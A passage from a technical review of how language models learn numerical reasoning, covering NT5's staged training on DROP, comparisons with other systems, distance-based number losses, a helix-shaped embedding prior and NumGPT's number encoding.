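- Numbers: about a million of GenBERT's exercises with almost no language in them.
- Generated text: more than two million of GenBERT's questions about passages written by a program.
- SQuAD, for general practice in reading.
- Question type: DROP questions for which the model predicts whether the answer is a number, a date, one phrase or several phrases.
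- DROP itself, which was part of every stage.

The question-type task was new. Yang and colleagues hoped that a model able to recognise a question's type would also choose a suitable way to answer it. For the question about the painting that sold above its estimate, the type is a number, which suggests a calculation. The model does not receive the type during testing.

T5 can learn several tasks at once because a label at the start of the input identifies the task. *NT5, a T5 model trained to perform numerical reasoning*, the Hugging Face page for a converted copy of the model, gives an example. The input is a label, then a question, then a passage about a missionary who travelled to New France in 1625 and spent 1629 to 1633 back in France. The question is how many years he stayed in New France before going back, and NT5 correctly answers 4 (1629 − 1625). But 1633 − 1629 is also 4, so the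 example doesn't show whether the model used the right dates.

When a stage combined several datasets, their sizes had to be balanced. DROP has 77,409 training questions, according to *Reflection of Thought* (2022), so it would make up only 7% of a plain mixture with a million number exercises. Yang and colleagues used temperature scaling, a method from the original T5 experiments:

share of a dataset ∝ (number of examples)^(1/T)

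With T = 1, each dataset's share is proportional to its size, and a higher T makes the shares more equal. At T = 2, DROP's share of that mixture would rise to 22%. The NT5 paper doesn't give the value of T.

### The five schedules

Yang and colleagues compared five schedules. The table shows the F1 score on DROP's development set at the end of each schedule, and it leaves out DROP where it was mixed with other data.

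| Schedule | Stages | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation 1 | numbers → generated text → question type → DROP alone | 68.53 |
| Validation 2 | the same, with a different way of choosing the best version | 69.60 |
| SQuAD 1 | numbers → generated text → SQuAD → question type → DROP alone | 70.31 |
| SQuAD 2 | numbers → generated text → SQuAD and question type together → DROP alone | 69.80 |
| Multitask | numbers, generated text and SQuAD together → question type → DROP alone | 66.47 |

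The SQuAD schedules started from weights that the model had learned in Validation 2. Yang and colleagues don't name the stage, but their scores suggest it was the end of the generated-text stage. They report that SQuAD raised F1 by an average of 3.06 points on dates, single phrases and lists of phrases. The three gains over the generated-text stage are 2.62, 2.67 and 3.90 points, which average 3.06. The average gain over the finished Validation 2 model would be only 1.38 points.

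### Choosing which version to carry forward

During each stage, the researchers saved versions of the model and started the next stage from the best one. After training on numbers, the Validation 1 schedule kept the version that did best on DROP's development set, while Validation 2 kept the one that did best on number exercises held out from training. In the second stage, which trained on generated text, Validation 1 used DROP's development set again and Validation 2 used held-out generated text.

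After the first stage of training, the version of the model chosen by its loss on number exercises had an F1 of 50.32, while the version chosen by its loss on DROP had 46.95, even though DROP was the target. This surprised Yang and colleagues, who attributed the gap to the difference between loss and DROP's scoring metrics.

A lower loss can go with a lower score. Suppose two versions of a model each answer two questions, and treat each answer as one token. The first version gives each correct answer a probability of 0.45 but gives a wrong answer 0.5, so it gets both questions wrong. Its average loss is −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80. The second version gives the correct answers 0.9 and 0.05. It gets one question right, but its average loss is higher, at about 1.55.

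This explains why the loss on DROP can be a poor guide, but not why the loss on number exercises was a better one. Perhaps the model soon began to memorise DROP's fairly small training set, so its loss on new DROP questions stopped improving while it was still learning arithmetic. The version chosen by its DROP loss would then have come from too early in the stage. Its lower score on number questions, 36.99 against 41.38, fits this explanation, but the paper doesn't report when either version was saved.

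The advantage had almost disappeared after the second stage, when the scores were 64.26 and 64.42.

### How much each stage added

The best schedule was SQuAD 1. The first row of this table is the baseline, a T5-Small trained on DROP and nothing else.

| Stage | F1, all questions | Gain | F1, number questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.64 | | 31.83 |
| Numbers | 50.32 | 5.68 | 41.38 |
| Generated text | 64.42 | 14.10 | 63.18 |
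| SQuAD | 67.06 | 2.64 | 65.68 |
| Question type | 69.17 | 2.11 | 68.69 |
| DROP alone | 70.31 | 1.14 | 70.39 |

Training on generated text accounts for 55% of the total gain of 25.67 points, and training on bare numbers for 22%. The other three stages together account for the remaining 23%. Validation 2, which skipped SQuAD, rose from 64.42 to 68.02 with question types and to 69.60 with DROP alone. On the test set, F1 rose from 45.90 for the baseline to 70.83 for the best model, and exact match rose from 41.97 to 67.00.

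These steps show when the score rose, but they don't fully isolate what each kind of data taught the model. The generated text always came after the bare numbers, so training on it could build on what the model had already learned. With GenBERT, either set alone brought most of the gain. Geva and colleagues also fine-tuned on DROP before measuring each set's effect, whereas the 50.32 in the table comes from a model still training on a mixture of DROP and number exercises. Some of what that model had learned about arithmetic may have raised its DROP score only later.

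It's even harder to tell whether the question-type task helped, because that stage also gave the model more training on DROP, and the final stage shows that DROP alone can raise the score. A fair test would replace the type labels with an equal amount of ordinary DROP training, but none of the five schedules did this.

Number questions account for more than nine tenths of the overall gain. F1 also rose from 67.42 to 72.35 on questions answered with a single phrase and from 55.44 to 63.43 on those answered with a list of phrases. On date questions it barely changed, from 53.28 to 53.85. The paper's error counts imply that there are only 157 date questions, and that the baseline got 69 exactly right and the best model 71. The practice with dates in GenBERT's exercises seems to have helped little on these questions.

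### Stages or everything at once?

Yang and colleagues expected the multitask schedule to do best, given the original T5 results, but it trailed SQuAD 1 by 3.84 points of F1 overall. The paper puts the gap at nearly 6 points, though that figure fits only number questions, where multitask scored 64.49 and SQuAD 1 scored 70.39. The multitask model was less than a point behind when the answer was a single phrase, and slightly ahead when it was a list of phrases.

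The comparison wasn't entirely fair. In the multitask schedule, the researchers chose the best version of the first stage on DROP alone, because they worried that the model would otherwise fit the artificial data too closely. Validation 1, which also relied on DROP in its early stages and didn't use SQuAD, finished at 68.53, only 2.06 points ahead of the multitask model. So the way of choosing versions may explain part of the gap. The amount of training could also matter, but the paper doesn't report how many steps each schedule took.

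The paper's abstract describes the datasets as increasing in difficulty, but no schedule reversed the order or started with generated text. The results give moderate support to training in stages, but they don't show whether the easier material has to come first.

### GenBERT, NumNet and QDGAT

Yang and colleagues compared NT5 with GenBERT and with NumNet and QDGAT (question directed graph attention network), two designs that have a separate part for reasoning with numbers. Both designs treat the numbers in a passage as points in a network of connections. Some versions use RoBERTa or ALBERT, later relatives of BERT, to process the language. The table gives the size of the pretrained model each system started from, where the paper reports it.

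| Model | Parameters | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, trained on DROP only | 60 million | 45.90 |
| NumNet | | 67.97 |
| NT5 | 60 million | 70.83 |
| GenBERT | 110 million | 72.4 |
| NumNet+ with RoBERTa | 355 million | 84.84 |
| QDGAT with RoBERTa | 355 million | 87.57 |
| QDGAT with ALBERT | | 90.10 |

NT5, the smaller model, came within 1.6 points of GenBERT but was clearly weaker at arithmetic. On the development set, NT5 scored 70.39 on number questions and GenBERT scored 75.2. GenBERT was also two or three points better on single phrases and dates. On lists of phrases, NT5 scored 63.43 and GenBERT only 24.2, because T5 can write several phrases one after another. GenBERT stayed ahead overall because number questions are about ten times as common as lists.

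The best specialised system beat NT5 by 19 points, but this doesn't prove that an arithmetic module is necessary, because the specialised systems also started from much larger language models. NumNet+ with RoBERTa scored 17 points more than the original NumNet, although both had a module for numbers.

Later results with larger T5 models support the claim better than NT5's own scores do. *Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned a T5 with 3 billion parameters on DROP and reported a test F1 of 82.1. An extra training stage on the paper's own generated questions raised this to 86.5, about a point below QDGAT with RoBERTa. A plain text-writing model can therefore come close to the specialised designs, but this one needed more than eight times as many parameters.

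### The remaining mistakes

In a sample of 100 wrong answers to number questions, Yang and colleagues found 38 with at least one partial digit match. This could mean that the model often does most of a calculation correctly, but some matches happen by chance. Two different two-digit numbers chosen at random share a digit in the same place about a fifth of the time. The paper doesn't define a partial match, so it's hard to judge how far 38 is above chance.

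The best model got 86 date questions wrong, 39 of which needed arithmetic. In nine of the others, the model did a calculation when it only had to copy a date from the passage. Heavy practice with arithmetic may encourage this mistake.

Of 100 wrong answers to questions that called for a phrase, 49 were on questions that needed skills missing from the exercises. Yang and colleagues compare this with a figure of 43%, which they credit to the DROP paper, but that figure matches the error analysis by Geva and colleagues instead. That sample also included number questions and counted questions that weren't numerical, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

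### How far do the results support the claim?

NT5 shows that a small, unmodified T5 can gain 25 points on DROP from extra training. It is less certain that the model learned a general skill, because Geva and colleagues chose the operations in their exercises to suit DROP.

Sivakumar and Moosavi (2023), in *FERMAT*, tested NT5 on different material. They started with 1,111 school word problems that take one or two steps to solve and changed the numbers in 18 ways, for example by writing them as words, adding decimals or making them larger. NT5 had no further training for the test. Here are some of its results beside those of FLAN-XL, a model 50 times its size:

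| Problems | NT5 | FLAN-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 8.2% | 22.9% |
| Addition | 11.2% | 8.6% |
| Subtraction | 17.9% | 7.7% |
| Multiplication | 0.6% | 11.7% |
| Division | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Random four-digit numbers | 6.2% | 0% |
| Random numbers above 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

NT5 beat the much larger model at the two operations it was trained on but almost completely failed at the other two. It was similarly limited by the size of the numbers. GenBERT's exercises use numbers up to 20,000, which covers all four-digit numbers. The numbers in the last row can be much larger, such as 323,640, and NT5 got none of those problems right. Even on numbers within the training range, its scores are low for a model that gets 70% of DROP's number questions right.

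Sivakumar and Moosavi then fine-tuned five models on 200,000 new word problems. Although NT5 was the smallest, it became the most accurate at addition (34.4%) and subtraction (31.2%). But it solved only about 1% of multiplication and division problems, while the other models solved 14% to 24% of the multiplication problems. They suggest that NT5 may be too small to learn new operations at this stage, or that its earlier training was too narrow. Both explanations fit the results, and distinguishing them would require testing a T5-Small without the earlier training.

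The differences between the schedules are also small, and Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs. *Reflection of Thought* counts 9,536 questions in DROP's development set. If a model gets 67% of them exactly right, the standard error is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 9,536) ≈ 0.005

or about half a point. This covers only luck in the choice of questions. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, and the paper's own numbers hint at how much that can matter. The two validation schedules were 0.16 points apart after generated text and then went through the same two stages, but finished 1.07 points apart. Some of that may come from real differences between their starting weights. Still, it is more than the 0.71 points by which SQuAD 1 beat Validation 2, and SQuAD 1 had an additional stage of training as well. The benefit of SQuAD is therefore uncertain. The gain of 25 points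 over the baseline is far too large to be an accident of this kind.

Using a larger model also helps. Yang and colleagues report that T5-Base, with 220 million parameters, scored 11 points higher than T5-Small when neither had extra number training. The extra training stages raised T5-Small's score by more than twice as much. The paper doesn't give a score for T5-Base with those stages, so we don't know whether the two gains add up. They may not, since the generated questions that Trivedi and colleagues used added only about four points to T5-Large and the 3-billion-parameter version, which already scored 77.1 and 82.1 on DROP's test set. Those questions differed from NT5's, so the comparison is rough.

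### Did NT5 split numbers into digits?

GenBERT couldn't learn its number exercises with BERT's ordinary tokeniser. The NT5 paper doesn't discuss how NT5 handled the same exercises, and other evidence is conflicting.

Two later groups say that NT5 split numbers into digits. Trivedi and colleagues write that they followed NT5 in splitting numbers into characters. Sivakumar and Moosavi skipped their digit-splitting step for NT5 because, they say, its tokeniser already did this.

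However, the copy of NT5 on Hugging Face, *nt5-small-rc1*, doesn't seem to have a special vocabulary for numbers. In the example about the missionary, the dates go into a standard T5 tokeniser as ordinary text, with no step that separates their digits. Only two tokens are listed as additions to T5's vocabulary, and neither is a digit. The vocabulary file is 792 kB, the same size as the one in *t5-small-tokenizer*, a copy of the standard tokeniser. Equal sizes don't prove that the files are identical, but they make a special number vocabulary unlikely.

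Both accounts could be true if the original program put spaces between digits before passing the text to the tokeniser. That would need no new vocabulary, and someone converting the weights could easily miss the step. Anyone who then used the copy as its example shows would give the model numbers in a form it wasn't trained on. Sivakumar and Moosavi took their models from Hugging Face, so the mismatch might have lowered NT5's scores in their test.

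If NT5 split numbers into digits and its baseline didn't, some of the gain credited to the training stages would come from the tokenisation. That effect could be large. An earlier study that did not split numbers into characters reported a development F1 of 64.6 for T5-Large on DROP. Trivedi and colleagues split them and got 76.1, and they attribute the improvement to the splitting. Other settings may also have differed, but 11.5 points is about as much as Yang and colleagues gained by moving from T5-Small to T5-Base.

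### What came after NT5

Other researchers have mostly used NT5 as a starting point or a comparison. For instance, *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023) included it in a test of reasoning about numbers in tables.

Trivedi and colleagues took the released weights and fine-tuned them again. This alone raised NT5's test F1 on DROP from 70.83 to 73.0, a bigger change than the one between the best and worst of the four staged schedules. They also fine-tuned NT5 on TAT-QA, which has questions about tables and text in financial reports, and on NumGLUE. Finally, they tried the version trained on DROP on a contrast set, in which small changes to DROP items lead to different answers. BART-Large, a much bigger text-writing model with no special number training, is a useful comparison because it had almost the same DROP score. These are the test F1 scores:

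| Test | NT5 | BART-Large | NT5 with the new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 73.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| DROP contrast set | 46.4 | 53.7 | 52.9 |
| TAT-QA | 51.9 | 43.9 | 52.8 |
| NumGLUE | 32.7 | 41.9 | 47.5 |

NT5's training improved its score on the financial reports, where the model also slightly outscored the plain T5 with 3 billion parameters (51.1). It did worse than BART-Large on NumGLUE's wider mix of tasks. Its 7-point deficit on the contrast set suggests it relied more on shortcuts that work on ordinary DROP questions, such as subtracting the only two large numbers in a passage.

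The last column shows NT5 after an extra stage of training on TeaBReaC, a set of 525,000 questions that Trivedi and colleagues designed to prevent such shortcuts. They took real questions, broke each into steps, and had a program write artificial passages in which skipping a step leads to a wrong answer. For a question about how many touchdowns Edward threw in the first quarter, the passage must also mention his touchdowns in other quarters and other players' touchdowns in the first. A model that ignores the name or the quarter will then miscount. The questions cover about 900 combinations of steps, and the program balances them so that a few common ones don't dominate. Although NT5 had already trained on GenBERT's exercises, this stage added 6.5 points on the contrast set and almost 15 on NumGLUE.

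*Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks* (2023) used a similar method, splitting numbers into digits and adding a stage of training on artificial multi-step arithmetic problems before fine-tuning.

Developers of large models now also use generated questions late in pretraining, though not because of NT5. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes question-and-answer data generated from the training sets of many public benchmarks. Like GenBERT's exercises, these data resemble the tests that researchers later use to evaluate the model. In a trial with 100 billion tokens of further training, adding the generated data raised the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. The average mathematics score rose only from 87.6 to 87.9.

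## Which other training tasks and losses teach number skills?

GenBERT and NT5 learned from generated exercises, with ordinary cross-entropy loss scoring their answers. Other researchers have tried different exercises, added losses that depend on how far a predicted number is from the correct one, or steered how a model stores numbers internally. The new exercises date from 2021 to 2024, and their designers tested them mostly on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

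### Filling in numbers that the text determines

In ordinary pretraining, a model usually can't work out a hidden number from the rest of the text. *Arithmetic-Based Pretraining* (Petrak, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2022) kept the fill-in-the-blank format but chose blanks that a reader could work out. For example, if a passage says that the town had 9,870 people and gained 2,475, the model can complete "The town now has ___ people."

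A program finds the examples by looking for a sentence that shares a name or topic with a passage or table. The sentence must also contain a number that appears there or can be worked out from the numbers there by ordering or simple arithmetic. DROP supplied 8,336 training examples. The model only has to copy the number in 41% of them and ordering is enough in 32%, so about a quarter need arithmetic. The model writes out the whole sentence because training it to write only the missing number made it worse at producing text.

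The same training stage teaches the model to recognise a number however the tokeniser cuts it. The model reads 108.89 once as single characters (1, 0, 8, ., 8, 9) and once in larger pieces (10, 8, ., 89), and the method averages the vectors of each version. A contrastive loss then pulls the two averages together and pushes them away from the other numbers in the same batch of examples. The two goals have equal weight:

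total loss = ½ × contrastive loss + ½ × cross-entropy on the sentence

The contrastive loss teaches the model to tell numbers apart, but it doesn't account for their size. For 0.72, both 0.73 and 5,000 count as wrong matches.

These are the exact-match scores on DROP, with and without the extra stage. (Flan-T5 is a T5 that Google trained further on many tasks, including arithmetic reasoning.)

| Model | Parameters | Without | With |
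|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 406 million | 36.0 | 45.6 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Flan-T5-Base | 220 million | 46.3 | 72.2 |

The table's scores without the extra stage are suspiciously low. T5-Base had an F1 of 14.6, while Yang and colleagues got 44.6 from the much smaller T5-Small by training it on DROP alone. BART-Large had an F1 of 39.3, against 73.3 in the tests by Trivedi and colleagues. Petrak and colleagues used half of the development set for testing, but that can't explain such large gaps. Their baselines may have had too little fine-tuning, in which case the extra stage partly made up for that. The Flan-T5 F1 scores of 94.4 and 97.7 are also oddly high, given that many of the answers weren't exactly right, and the second is above the human score.

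BART's score on DROP varied widely with the source of its practice examples. It did slightly better after practising on tables from scientific papers (47.7) than on DROP's own passages (45.6), even though the tables supplied only 4,859 examples. Practising on 412,053 examples from biographies lowered the score to 6.0. Petrak and colleagues think the amount of arithmetic made the difference. About 68% of the examples from scientific tables involve multiplying or dividing, compared with 23% of those from biographies. The scores come from the best single runs, so the two-point difference means little, but the gap between 47.7 and 6.0 is unlikely to be luck.

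Accuracy on the fill-in task itself shows how much each part of the method contributed. On DROP passages, the trained model filled in 6.3% of the numbers correctly with BART's usual tokeniser. Splitting numbers into characters raised this to 29.4%, and the contrastive loss added only 1.2 points more. On the scientific tables, the contrastive loss helped much more, raising accuracy from 12.3% to 24.7%.

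### Learning to run programs

*Reasoning Like Program Executors* (Pi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced POET, a method that gives a model a program and some data and trains it to write the program's output. Existing software runs the programs to produce exact answers for training. One version of POET uses arithmetic expressions, another uses logic, and the most complex uses SQL, a language for querying databases. For example, given a table of towns and a query for the largest value in the population column, the model might have to write 12,345.

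Database software can answer any valid query, so people don't have to label the examples. The queries contain little ordinary prose, but many have the same structure as a DROP question, which requires finding the relevant entries and then counting, comparing or adding them.

The SQL-trained version of BART-Large had an F1 of 80.6 on DROP, and *Reflection of Thought* got 80.0 when it repeated the fine-tuning on DROP. Trivedi and colleagues got 73.3 from BART-Large without SQL training, so the gain is about seven points. This is only a rough estimate because the groups used different settings.

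PReasM (2021), a version of T5, also learned from tables, but in ordinary language. A program turned Wikipedia tables into short paragraphs with questions about them, covering 16 skills such as comparing numbers. Training could also shift toward the skills the model was getting wrong, whereas NT5 followed a fixed schedule.

### Choosing numbers and an operation for a calculator

Veerendranath, Shah and Ghate (2024), in *Pre-Calc*, trained models to prepare a sum for a calculator. They used 4,225 school word problems. For BERT and its relative RoBERTa, they turned each problem into two tasks. Take "In 1990 the town had 9,870 people, and it has gained 2,475 since. How many live there now?" The model has to mark 9,870 and 2,475 as numbers that the calculation needs, leave 1990 unmarked, and choose addition from the four basic operations. Its loss is

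loss = cross-entropy for the operation + λ × cross-entropy for the marks

with λ set to 1. The researchers left out problems that combine different operations.

The models soon marked about 99% of the tokens correctly but never chose the right operation more than 75% of the time. This suggests that finding the numbers in a short problem is much easier than working out what to do with them.

In most of the later tests, the models didn't use a calculator, so the training served only as practice. It raised BERT's score from 62.4 to 76.0 and RoBERTa's from 59.3 to 78.0 on the part of EQUATE based on Reddit posts. On a set of multiple-choice questions about quantities, RoBERTa gained almost nine points, but BERT lost about three.

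Veerendranath and colleagues also trained Flan-T5 to write an expression for a calculator when a question needs arithmetic, and to answer other questions in words. Its score rose from 41.6 to 80.3 on the EQUATE questions made from arithmetic problems, but fell from 85.7 to 71.3 on another part of EQUATE that depends more on reading. A version trained only on text, without the calculator, also fell to 73.4 on the reading part, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples and very little from the calculator.

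### Making the loss depend on distance

All of these methods still score a number's tokens with cross-entropy, which ignores how far off a wrong digit is. Zausinger and colleagues add a second term, called the number token loss, whenever the correct token is a number. If the correct digit is y and the model gives digit j the probability p(j), then

number token loss = p(0) × |y − 0| + p(1) × |y − 1| + … + p(9) × |y − 9|

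total loss = cross-entropy + λ × number token loss

with λ normally set to 0.3. This is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to put all of it on the right digit. They also tried a squared version, which works out the average digit that the model predicts and squares its distance from the correct one:

squared version = (y − [p(0) × 0 + p(1) × 1 + … + p(9) × 9])²

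Suppose the correct digit is 4 and a model gives it a probability of 0.6. The table shows how the losses depend on which digits get the other 0.4.

| Other digits | Cross-entropy | Squared version | Number token loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (0.4) | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| 9 (0.4) | 0.51 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| 0 and 8 (0.2 each) | 0.51 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.99 |

The last column adds 0.3 times the number token loss to the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the same in every row, while the number token loss is five times as high for 9 as for 5. The last row shows the weakness of the squared version, where the two errors cancel and the loss is zero because the average of 0 and 8 is 4.

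In their main test, Zausinger and colleagues trained T5-Base on about 26 million generated mathematics questions. The new loss raised accuracy from 64% to 75% on question types seen in training, and from 36.7% to 43.2% on harder ones, such as those with bigger numbers or longer sums. It also raised the 3-billion-parameter T5's accuracy on GSM8K from 13.5% to 17.7%. The new loss adds almost no computing time, and it made no difference on a reading test with few numbers in its answers.

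### Is it the loss or the tokeniser?

Zausinger and colleagues usually replaced T5's ordinary tokeniser with one that splits numbers into single digits. In a smaller experiment, they varied the tokeniser and the loss separately. These are the accuracies of T5-Small on additions and subtractions longer than those in training:

| | Ordinary tokeniser | Single digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5% | 9% |
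| With number token loss | 6% | 10% |

Splitting numbers into single digits added four points, and the new loss added one. On sums of lengths seen in training, the model that used single digits did slightly better without the new loss.

Elsewhere the paper reports 5% for cross-entropy and 10% for the number token loss. Those figures match the top left and bottom right of the table, so that comparison seems to have changed the tokeniser as well as the loss. The main test may also have changed both, since the paper calls its baseline "vanilla T5", so it is hard to know how much of the 11-point gain came from the loss.

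The case for the loss is stronger when an answer can be close without being exact. Zausinger and colleagues also trained T5-Small to predict how funny people would find a joke. Splitting numbers into digits didn't help by itself, but adding the new loss to the single-digit model cut its typical error from 2.02 to 1.81. That is about the same as the 1.82 for a version of T5 with a special output that produces a number directly.

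Song and Bahri found that models trained with plain cross-entropy could do about as well as models with such outputs. But they tested only models that write numbers alone, digit by digit. They suspect that a general language model would do worse if its vocabulary lacks single-digit tokens or if it sometimes picks a token that isn't part of a number.

### Losses for whole numbers

The number token loss weights every digit equally. If the correct answer is 4,271, a model that puts all its probability on 5,271 has the same number token loss as one that puts it all on 4,272, though the first error is a thousand times as large.

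*Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (Fei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) penalizes each digit by its distance from the correct one and adds a penalty for the error in the full number. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which can reward a finished answer instead of scoring its tokens one by one.

Distance losses can also make a model too confident or not confident enough. According to *DEL* (2026), the number token loss concentrates too much probability on one digit, while the discretized distance loss, which compares the model's probabilities with a target that gives some probability to digits near the correct one, spreads it too widely. The right amount of spread depends on the task, because a sum has only one correct answer while an estimate of tomorrow's temperature should allow for uncertainty.

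### Pulling numbers towards a helix

Some researchers have trained the model's internal vectors directly. Bai and colleagues did this by making a small model predict the running sums in a multiplication. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) adds a loss that pushes a new model to arrange numbers in a helix, as trained models tend to do, before it has learned to add. The researchers call such a loss a manifold prior, where a manifold is a curve or surface on which the vectors should lie.

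The loss compares the model's vectors for a set of numbers with the numbers' ideal points on the helix. It does so indirectly, through a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). One table, K, records how similar the model's vectors for each pair of numbers are, after subtracting the average vector. A second table, K′, does the same for the points on the helix. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

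CKA = (sum of K × K′ over all pairs) / (size of K × size of K′)

where the size of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The full loss is then

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ × (1 − CKA)

with the last term averaged over the layers where it applies. A CKA of 1 means that the vectors have exactly the target's shape.

For example, using only the numbers 0, 5 and 10 and a circle of period 10, 0 and 10 share a point and 5 is opposite. If a model stores the three numbers at equal steps along a line, its CKA with the circle is 0, so the added loss is at its maximum. If training moves 0 and 10 together and keeps 5 apart, CKA rises to 1 and the added loss falls to zero. Rotating, shifting or rescaling the whole arrangement doesn't change CKA or the loss, so the model can put it wherever there is room in its vectors.

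Hong and colleagues trained models from scratch on 300 million tokens, mostly educational web pages. Every stretch of about 500 tokens ended with one addition problem using numbers up to 999, so arithmetic made up 2% of the training data. The helix loss was active only between 5% and 40% of the way through training. They tested the models throughout on sums they hadn't seen, and averaged the accuracy over the whole of training:

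| Parameters | Without the helix | With the helix |
|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 18.4% | 69.9% |
| 190 million | 29.1% | 78.5% |
| 505 million | 24.4% | 77.4% |

Each figure is an average of eight runs at the best learning rate for that version. When arithmetic made up 7% of the data, the helix raised the average by 23 to 36 points at nine model sizes, up to 1.07 billion parameters.

Average accuracy over training mainly measures how fast a model learns. A model that gets everything wrong for the first half of training and everything right for the second averages 50%. In one set of runs with 7% arithmetic, final accuracy was 93.9% without the helix and 99.4% with it, a much smaller gap than the one between the averages.

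Any extra loss might help, so Hong and colleagues also trained the 53-million-parameter model with a shuffled helix. It uses the same points but assigns them to the wrong numbers, so 47 might get the point that belongs to 812. The shuffled helix lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points with 2% arithmetic and by 24 with 7%, so each number needs to be matched to its correct point.

A separate experiment tested Fu and colleagues' finding that a model can have strong number waves without being able to use them. It used a target with the same waves as the helix but with the remainders, such as the last digit, mixed up. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the normal helix raised accuracy by 29.5 points, while the altered one lowered it by 2.4 points.

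### When the helix doesn't help

A number up to 999 is a single token in these models, so nothing in the token for 47 indicates that it consists of four tens and seven units. The helix supplies that information, but so does a tokeniser that splits numbers into digits. In runs with two-digit numbers and 7% arithmetic, the model needed this much training to reach 90% accuracy:

| How the model reads numbers | Without the helix | With the helix |
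|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 205 million tokens | 37 to 41 million |
| Single digits | 31 million tokens | 20 to 33 million |

The learning rate in these runs wasn't tuned for the version without the helix, which may exaggerate the first gap. Even so, digit tokens speed up learning about as much as the helix does, and adding the helix to them makes little difference. Single-digit tokens are the simpler solution for a developer who can choose the tokeniser.

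The helix also helps with only some operations. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned partly trained versions of OLMo 2 7B on a mixture of addition, subtraction and multiplication. In the two earliest versions, the helix raised accuracy by 12 to 21 points on addition and subtraction but lowered it by 11 or 12 points on multiplication. They tried several other shapes for multiplication, including a logarithmic scale, but none helped in the format used for training.

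The effect of the helix loss also depends on when it is applied. When OLMo 2 was fine-tuned at different stages of its original training, the loss helped while the model was still learning to add and hurt once it had learned. For all four model sizes, it hurt when accuracy without it was already above about 80%. The loss also works less well when it starts at the first step than when it starts slightly later.

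In another test, the numbers from 700 to 999 appeared in web pages but never in an addition problem. Without the helix, models added them correctly at most about 11% of the time. Keeping a helix loss on until the end of training raised this to 99%. But when the researchers gave a number another number's helix position, the model nearly always answered as if it had read the other number. The model had learned to add helix positions, and it got each number's position from the loss rather than working out the number's value from the web pages.

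*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* describes a related extra loss, which fine-tunes a model to reduce the error of a probe for a number's size. Hong and colleagues first tried a probe-like loss for the helix and found that it had almost no effect. With 90 numbers and 4,096 values in each vector, a probe could match the vectors to any target, even a shuffled one, so the loss could fall without the model rearranging them. They therefore chose CKA, but a probe for size has a much simpler target and could behave differently.

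### Adding more mathematical text

Developers of today's large models mostly rely on data. They put large amounts of mathematical text and generated problems into pretraining or mid-training, and the usual cross-entropy does the rest. The experiments with the helix happen to include a test of this approach, because Hong and colleagues also varied the amount of arithmetic. These are the average accuracies of their 53-million-parameter model:

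| Training data | Tokens of arithmetic | Without the helix | With the helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million tokens, 2% arithmetic | 6 million | 18.4% | 69.9% |
| 300 million tokens, 7% arithmetic | 21 million | 66.1% | 88.9% |
| 1.2 billion tokens, 2% arithmetic | 24 million | 68.7% | 85.1% |

Training on roughly four times as much arithmetic helped the model almost as much as the helix did. The comparison in the last row is slightly unfair because longer training leaves more time after the model has learned to add, which raises the average. The second row doesn't have that problem. The result suggests that extra losses are most useful when numerical examples are scarce, as they are for long or rare numbers in ordinary text.

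Such clean comparisons are harder to find for large models. The trial with generated questions in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* barely raised the average mathematics score, which was already high. That score covers mathematics in general, so we can't tell from it how the data affected counting or subtraction.

The scale of this training has grown. Geva and colleagues trained GenBERT on 3.5 million generated examples. Even at 200 tokens each, a high estimate, that is 700 million tokens, less than 1% of the 100 billion in Nvidia's trial. The small training stages of 2020 and 2021 were also narrower, with exercises designed around DROP. A large mixture of mathematical text is less likely to leave out a basic operation such as multiplication, but training on it takes far more compute.

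Few people can afford to repeat pretraining. For existing models, Ni concludes that fine-tuning on varied numerical examples works more reliably than changing how the model represents numbers. Ni also cites reinforcement learning research in which rewarding each correct step of a solution made arithmetic more reliable than rewarding only the final answer did.

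## Does it help to give numbers their own encoding?

Extra losses train a model to treat numbers differently, but it still reads and writes them as ordinary tokens. Other researchers have replaced or extended those tokens, using a formula that computes each number's vector from its value. The model can then place 347 near 348 without having seen either in text.

Such an encoding has to balance representing a number's size against preserving its exact digits. If 347 and 348 have almost the same vector, the encoding shows that they are close in size, but the model can easily confuse them. If their vectors differ sharply, the model can tell the digits apart more easily but has to learn from examples that the numbers are close. The encoding also has to work in reverse, turning the model's final vector back into a number.

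### NumGPT: leading digits and an exponent

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *NumGPT*, split each number as scientific notation does, so that 347 becomes 3.47 × 10². The exponent, 2, has a learned vector of 16 values, much like an ordinary token. The leading part, 3.47, gets 48 values from a formula. It uses 48 fixed points, spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the value for a point q is

exp(−(3.47 − q)² / 0.25)

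This is close to 1 when q is near 3.47 and close to 0 when it is far away. The two nearest points, 3.19 and 3.62, get the values 0.73 and 0.92. For 348 they get 0.72 and 0.93, so the model receives almost the same code for both numbers. The code isn't smooth everywhere, though, because between 999 and 1,000 the exponent changes and the leading part drops from 9.99 to 1.

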